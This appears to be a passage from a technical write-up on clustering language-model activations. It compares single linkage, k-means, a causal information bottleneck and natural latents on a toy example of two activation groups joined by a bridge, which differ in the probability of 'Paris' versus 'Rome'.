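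No tolerance divides these activations into two classes. At tolerances from 0.01 to just below 0.04, each group has members that are too far apart to be similar, although a chain joins them. At 0.04, a chain also crosses the bridge and joins the two groups. Without the bridge, any tolerance from 0.04 to just below 0.56 would give two classes.

To find the cores, we might combine single linkage at ε = 0.03 with k-means for two and three classes. All three clusterings keep each group of 100 together, and single linkage puts every bridge activation in a class of its own. The two groups are therefore the cores, and the bridge is unassigned. If we leave out single linkage, each core also includes the three bridge activations nearest to it. If we instead add single linkage at ε = 0.005, each group splits into five parts.

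For k-means with two classes, Li and Cao's condition number is about 0.001 without the bridge. With the bridge, the two classes almost touch and the number rises to about 11,000, which makes the general guarantee useless. Their corresponding number for points as deep as the original groups is only about 0.3, so a clustering with a nearly minimal k-means objective must place the 200 activations in those groups correctly, though it may misplace some of the bridge.

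For the causal information bottleneck, let T have two states and suppose the experimenter picks each of the 213 activations equally often. In the symmetric solution, an activation that gives "Paris" probability p belongs to the lower state to degree

1 / (1 + e^−βλ(1−2p)),

where λ is the log-odds of "Rome" over "Paris" in the lower state. A larger β makes the transition steeper:

| Probability of "Paris" | Result from cores | Membership in lower state, β = 5 | Membership in lower state, β = 20 |
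|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Lower core | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | Unassigned | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.42 | Unassigned | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.46 | Unassigned | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | Unassigned | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At γ = 1, the transition becomes a sharp boundary between two states, and the activation at 0.50 can go on either side. The two states retain 97% of the control over the next token that choosing among all 213 activations would give. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0.18 to 0.82, two states would retain only about 73%. The higher figure is good evidence for two broad groups, although it does not determine where to divide the bridge. If we allow 23 states at γ = 1, the method returns one state for each distinct effect.

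The continuous coordinate here is the probability of "Paris". It gives the exact position of every bridge activation, and a histogram of its values would show two tall peaks with a few values between them. But with only two tokens, this coordinate is the effect itself, so it does not simplify anything. A continuous coordinate would be more useful with a large vocabulary, if one number determined thousands of token probabilities.

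For natural latents, let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of tokens that the model samples under the same activation, and let Λ record whether the probability of "Paris" is at most 0.50. The errors depend on the size of the batches:

| Tokens in each batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | Less than 0.001 |
| 25 | Less than 0.08 | At most about 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.68 |

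One token is not enough to identify the class. An unlimited number identifies it perfectly but also reveals which of the 23 effects the activation has, so the two batches share far more information than Λ contains. With 25 tokens, the sampling error is large enough to hide the differences within each group but small enough to distinguish the groups, and the bridge causes most of the remaining error. The theorem limits the uncertainty in translating between two such variables to about 0.66 bits, compared with the 1 bit in Λ. This guarantee is weak and holds only for an interpreter who has a reason to look at about 25 tokens.
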